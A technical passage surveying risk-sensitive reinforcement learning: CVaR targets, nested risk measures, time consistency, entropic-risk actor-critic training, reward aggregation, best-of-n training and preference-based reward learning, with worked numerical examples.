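The paper also shows that no single policy works for all degrees of caution. In a version of the task with three actions in the first state, agents that start with α at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach that state with a risk level of 0.5, yet each needs a different action there. The paper recommends training a separate policy for each starting level, and says that methods based on a running total have the same restriction. That seems too pessimistic about running totals. In the table of targets above, one row of shortfalls serves both α = 1/2 and α = 1/4, because α affects only the search over b. Risk levels still have the practical advantage of always lying between 0 and 1, so the same grid suits any task.

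### Which objectives qualify

Ávila Pires and colleagues study which objectives dynamic programming can optimise with a stock in the state. Their algorithm stores a whole return distribution for each augmented state and picks the action whose distribution, shifted by the stock, scores best. The objective has to meet two conditions:

- If one set of return distributions is at least as good as another from every starting state, it is still at least as good when the starting state is random.
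- Multiplying all returns by γ never reverses a ranking.

They prove that if an objective violates either condition, there is a task in which the algorithm can pick a suboptimal action even when it knows the best return distribution for everything that follows. CVaR violates the condition on random starting states, so the algorithm has to optimise the shortfall below a target instead.

They also prove that a Markov reward on the state and stock can express only objectives that are expected utilities and meet the condition on γ. Recording the time as well removes the condition on γ, but the objective must still be an expected utility, however much memory is added.

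For tasks with no limit on their length, the guarantee also assumes that the score changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the returns. Suppose an agent cares only about whether its return is above 0, and at each step it can either take a reward of 1 and stop or get 0 and continue. With γ below 1, waiting one more step doesn't lower the score, because the return will still be positive when the agent finally takes the 1. The algorithm can therefore choose to wait at every step and never collect anything. The squared distance used for the mean-variance objective doesn't satisfy the assumption either, so the guarantee for that objective covers only tasks of limited length. Ávila Pires and colleagues don't know whether the assumption is necessary.

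In undiscounted tasks of limited length, an algorithm that stores whole return distributions can optimise slightly more objectives than a reward can express. Consider an objective that scores a policy 1 if it has no chance of a negative return and 0 otherwise. A coin toss between a gain and a loss scores 0, the same as a certain loss. An expected utility would rank the toss above the certain loss, so this objective isn't one. But mixing can only create ties, not reverse a ranking, and the algorithm can still optimise the objective. It is an open question whether the algorithm can optimise anything other than an expected utility in discounted tasks of unlimited length.

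To test the approach, Ávila Pires and colleagues trained a neural network that receives the stock as an extra input. In one experiment, the agent moves around a four-by-four grid. A safe corner gives a reward of 1, and another corner gives a reward of 3 but is surrounded by squares that give −2 half the time. The risky corner is better on average. They trained the agent 30 times, varying the starting stock during training, then ran each trained agent at several levels of α without retraining it. At low levels the agents went to the safe corner, and at higher levels they went to the risky one more often.

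Some runs ended with a return of 0, which is a bad result at any level of α. The researchers suggest that the network sometimes wrongly estimates that every action will meet the target, so all actions tie and the agent moves at random. The update divides the remaining target by γ at every step, so if the agent wanders for long enough, the target grows beyond anything the agent can still earn.

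## What can a designer use when risk matters?

Keeping a target in the state preserves the original objective, but the designer has to search for the right target and the agent has to keep track of it. Other methods change the objective or the recursion that computes values. Several are easier to train, but they don't always measure the risk of the return.

### Applying CVaR at every step

Nested CVaR replaces the average over next states in the usual recursion with a CVaR. Without discounting, the value of a state is

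V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s,a) + CVaR of V(s′) at level α ],

where s′ is the random next state. In the earlier choice on heads between A (a sure 1) and B (0 with probability 0.4, otherwise 3), with a sure 3 on tails, the agent picks A at α = 1/2 and ends up with an overall CVaR of 1, whereas committing to B would give 1.8.

In exchange for the lost 0.8, the agent has no reason to abandon its plan and needs to remember only the current state. The loss can be much larger in longer tasks. Suppose ten fair coins each pay 0 or 1. The worst half of the totals averages 3.77, but nested CVaR is 0 because it takes the worst half of each toss, which is 0. It therefore values the ten tosses as if they all paid 0, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024.

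Some designers may want as much caution as nested CVaR gives. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2025) describes ordinary CVaR as favouring actions that do well in general, and nested CVaR as keeping the agent out of catastrophic states. But the value of nested CVaR is hard to interpret, as both *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) and Delage's *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Risk Averse Sequential Decision Making* (2025) mention. The plan with B returns 0 with probability 0.2 and 3 otherwise. If a single random event determines the return, nested CVaR is 1.8. If the coin lands first and B's reward is drawn afterwards, it is 0.6, the CVaR of B alone. The return distribution is the same in both cases, so nested CVaR isn't a function of it.

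*Beyond CVaR* (2025) points out that consistent preferences guarantee a consistent policy only if the optimal policy is unique. In the example, if the agent can also choose between 1 and 3 on tails, nested CVaR with A on heads is 1 either way. A plan to take 1 on tails is therefore optimal before the toss, but after tails, 3 is the better choice. Working backwards avoids this problem because it picks the best action at every state.

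A Markov reward can be chosen so that its best policy is also best for nested CVaR, because nested CVaR has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. In a task of limited length, the state must include the number of steps left. But a Markov reward can't match how nested CVaR ranks all policies. Suppose a fair coin sends the agent to one of two states, and in each the agent chooses a reward of 0 or 1. At α = 1/2, nested CVaR is 1 if the agent chooses 1 in both states and 0 otherwise. To tie the three policies that score 0, a Markov reward must give both actions the same value in each state, which makes the fourth policy tie with them too.

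Nesting also works with other risk measures, and some are easier to learn than CVaR. Delage uses expectiles, which Q-learning can estimate with a small change. Standard Q-learning adjusts its estimate to reduce squared error, which moves it toward the mean. Weighting overestimates more heavily than underestimates gives a lower value. If overestimates count nine times as much, a fair gamble between 0 and 2 is worth 0.2 instead of 1. Delage reports a proof that this version converges when the algorithm stores a separate value for each state and action.

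### Which risk measures are consistent over time

Nested CVaR gains consistency by giving up its dependence on the return distribution alone. Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, prove that almost every risk measure faces this choice. In terms of scores where higher is better, they require that:

- The score depends only on the distribution of the outcome.
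- Adding a sure amount raises the score by that amount.
- Improving outcomes never lowers the score, and any chance of a loss, with no chance of a gain, gives a score below 0.
- Replacing the uncertain future at any step with its certainty equivalent leaves the initial score unchanged. This is their definition of time consistency.

Only entropic risk satisfies all of these conditions, counting its risk-seeking versions and its limits, the mean and the worst case. If we drop the condition on sure amounts and add some continuity conditions, the certainty equivalent of any expected utility qualifies. Marthe and colleagues arrived at nearly the same family by asking what dynamic programming can optimise.

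The proof builds large gambles out of tiny ones. It starts with a fair bet that wins or loses ε, and adds the compensation that makes the agent indifferent to it. Some exponential utility function implies the same indifference. By time consistency, the agent is also indifferent to a chain of such compensated bets, whatever rule decides when the chain stops. With suitable stopping rules, the final totals can approximate any bounded gamble. As ε shrinks, the agent must therefore value every gamble according to an exponential utility function.

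If a designer already has a policy that no other policy uniformly beats, Shapiro and Li show how to construct nested risk measures under which it is time consistent. Like the reward of 0 for right actions and −1 for wrong ones, this requires the designer to know the policy first. For CVaR, adjusting the level over time also achieves time consistency, as in precommitted CVaR, but *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) notes that the levels are not easy to derive. The paper's own agent for ordinary CVaR commits in advance instead. Training adjusts the target and the neural network together to improve the CVaR of simulated totals, so it needs no recursion.

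With discounting, Porteus's recursion is a nested version of entropic risk that keeps β fixed at every step. *Beyond Expectation* (2026) proves that, for a cautious agent, this recursion underestimates the entropic risk of the discounted return. Suppose β = 1, γ = 0.5, and a gamble one step later pays 0 or 2 with equal probability. The nested version values the gamble at 0.566 when it occurs, then discounts that to 0.283. The original objective discounts the payoffs to 0 and 1 before applying β, which gives 0.380. In the paper's worst-case bound, the gap compounds with the length of the task.

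### Training on exponentials

Entropic risk keeps its meaning and consistency in undiscounted tasks, so it is an attractive choice if it fits the designer's attitude to risk. Its remaining difficulty is numerical instability, as seen in the pole-balancing task. An actor-critic algorithm trains one neural network, the actor, to choose actions and another, the critic, to estimate their value. For entropic risk, the critic must learn averages of exp(−βG). At β = 1, a return of 200 makes exp(−βG) about 10⁻⁸⁷, which rounds to 0 in standard 32-bit arithmetic, and a return of −200 makes it too large to store.

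Granados and Pacheco use the same remedy as in that task: the critic outputs the exponent. If x is its current estimate and y is the target, both as exponents, the update contains the factor

eˣ(eˣ − eʸ) = exp(x + max(x,y)) × f(x,y), where f always lies between −1 and 1.

Only the first part can explode or vanish, so the algorithm rescales it within each batch and caps its exponent. The actor's update needs no exponentials because it follows the gradient of the critic's output.

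The algorithm was tested on three simulated robots. In one region of the track, the reward included random noise with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 10 (7 for one robot). Over ten training runs per task, the agents largely avoided the noisy region. They earned more than an earlier exponential actor-critic in every task. Compared with the mean-variance policy iteration of Zhang, Liu and Whiteson, they did better on the most complex robot and earned about as much on the other two.

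These tasks test numerical stability well but attitudes to risk poorly. The noise is drawn independently at each step, so an agent can lower the variance of the return just by avoiding noisy steps. Unlike in coin-and-choice, it never has to offset an earlier result. The training target also multiplies the next value by γ while keeping β fixed, so with discounting the algorithm optimises a nested objective. Granados and Pacheco acknowledge that their remedies may not stabilise every task and that β needs tuning for each task.

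### Replacing the sum of rewards

*Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the rewards and states as they are and changes how the rewards combine. The method needs a starting value for a statistic, a rule that updates the statistic with each reward r, and a final step that turns the statistic into a score. For the average reward, the statistic is a count and a sum, and the final step divides the sum by the count. For the discounted maximum, the rule is max(r, γm), where m is the discounted maximum of the later rewards. For the exponential utility, the statistic u starts at 0, and the rule replaces it with 1 − exp(−βr)(1 − u).

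They built these rules into three standard learning algorithms. In a simulated moon landing, maximising the smallest reward produced a cautious descent. When they instead maximised the discounted sum of rewards minus their variance, the lander stayed in the air until the run ended, because landing brings an unusually large reward and crashing an unusually large penalty. In a portfolio task, they optimised the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by its standard deviation over time. Their method reached 1.12 on test data, against 0.48 and 0.29 for two alternatives. The standard deviations across five training runs were between 0.79 and 1.22, so this is only weak evidence that the method is better.

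The variance here is the variance of rewards within one run, which can rank policies in the opposite order to the variance of the return. In coin-and-choice, the repeat policy gets either two 1s or two 0s, so its rewards never vary within a run, although its return has the highest variance of the three policies. The reverse policy always gets one 1 and one 0, so its within-run variance is ¼ and its return variance is 0. A designer who penalised within-run variance to make returns predictable would therefore get the repeat policy, the worst of the three for that purpose.

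More generally, the expected value of any such score is an expected utility over histories, so it satisfies independence and can't express the variance or CVaR of the return. Tang and colleagues note that in random environments the expected aggregate can differ from the aggregate of expected rewards, and they leave a full investigation to future work.

### Training on the best of several samples

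A reward can escape the independence axiom if it depends on more than one run. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, train language models this way. The model samples n answers to the same prompt, and the training objective is the highest reward among them. They show that its expected value is

∫₀¹ q(u^(1/n)) du,

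where q gives the quantiles of the reward for a single answer. This is a distortion risk measure, the class that also contains CVaR, but it is optimistic. With n = 2, the weight on a quantile rises steadily from 0 at the worst outcome to 2 at the best. CVaR at α = 1/2 puts a weight of 2 on the whole worst half and 0 on the rest.

Each task has a single step, so rewards don't accumulate as they do in an MDP's return, and the randomness comes from the model's own sampling. GX-Chen and colleagues add a second source by drawing the reward function itself at random, to represent ambiguous requests or unreliable judges. Suppose two equally likely reward functions each accept a different answer. Always giving one answer scores 0.5. Giving each answer half the time scores 0.75 with n = 2, because the two samples include the accepted answer three times out of four. In a test on mathematics problems,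 eight judges scored the answers, and only six, three or one of them had the correct solution, depending on the setup. The method coped better with the unreliable judges than standard training or two cautious ways of combining the judges' scores did.

A more cautious objective would average the minimum return from two independent runs instead of the maximum. In coin-and-choice, this average is 1 for reverse, 0.625 for toss and 0.5 for repeat, which is the order that all three risk measures give. The average equals the mean return minus half the average gap between the two returns. A designer could estimate it without bias from pairs of runs, but the reward for one run would then depend on what happened in the other.

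### Expressive power and tractability

Subramani and colleagues looked for a single language that covers every objective among 17 ways of specifying objectives. Five of the more practical ones can each express a task that the other four cannot, so none of them covers every objective. These five include reward machines, long-run average reward, and temporal logic, which scores a policy by the probability that a statement such as "the agent eventually reaches the goal" is true.

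Subramani and colleagues suspect, but don't prove, that none of the specifications at the top of their ranking is tractable to optimise in general, although these can express everything below them. Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved that the same trade-off exists for variance, using the puzzle of splitting numbers into groups with equal sums. Entropic risk is an exception, because it goes beyond Markov rewards with a fixed discount but is still easy to optimise in a known, undiscounted MDP. The loss of tractability therefore depends on the objective, and it makes sense for a designer to choose the least expressive specification that covers the task.

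### Rewards learned from people's choices

Designers often don't write the reward themselves. In reward learning, people compare pairs of recorded runs, and an algorithm fits a reward that explains their choices. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual assumptions that each person has one hidden utility, equal to the return under some unknown reward, and that the person picks the better of two runs more reliably when the runs differ more in utility.

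If the fitted reward is one number per transition, the impossibility results apply to it. Repeat, reverse and toss tie under every such reward, including the fitted one, however many comparisons people make. Skalse and Abate conclude that these models are misspecified in many situations, and they call for methods that don't assume a Markov reward. Subramani and colleagues make the same point about the reward models in earlier work, including one that taught a simulated robot to do backflips.

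Suppose a person has the exponential utility with β = 1 and compares ending with 1 to ending with 0 in coin-and-choice. The utility difference is 0.632 after tails and 0.233 after heads. Under the standard logistic model of choice, the person picks 1 about 65% of the time after tails and 56% after heads. A Markov reward has to use the same difference after tails and heads. With equal numbers of comparisons after each, the best fit is about 0.43, which predicts 61% in both cases. Collecting more comparisons would only make the estimate of 0.43 more precise.

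A more flexible model wouldn't be enough for variance and CVaR, because comparisons of single runs can't distinguish someone who cares about either measure from someone who is risk-neutral. Both measures rank single runs in the same order as the return does. People would have to compare policies instead, for instance by looking at a batch of runs from each, and the model would have to score each batch as a whole.

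Drago and colleagues extend reward learning by letting people say that two runs are incomparable, as when one is faster and the other safer, and by fitting a separate utility for each goal. This makes training harder. With two or more goals, no model that behaves sensibly for large differences has a convex training loss, so an algorithm can get stuck at a poor fit. The approach drops completeness but keeps the other axioms of expected utility, including independence. It can therefore represent a person who won't trade safety for speed, but not one who wants to limit the average loss in the worst 5% of runs.
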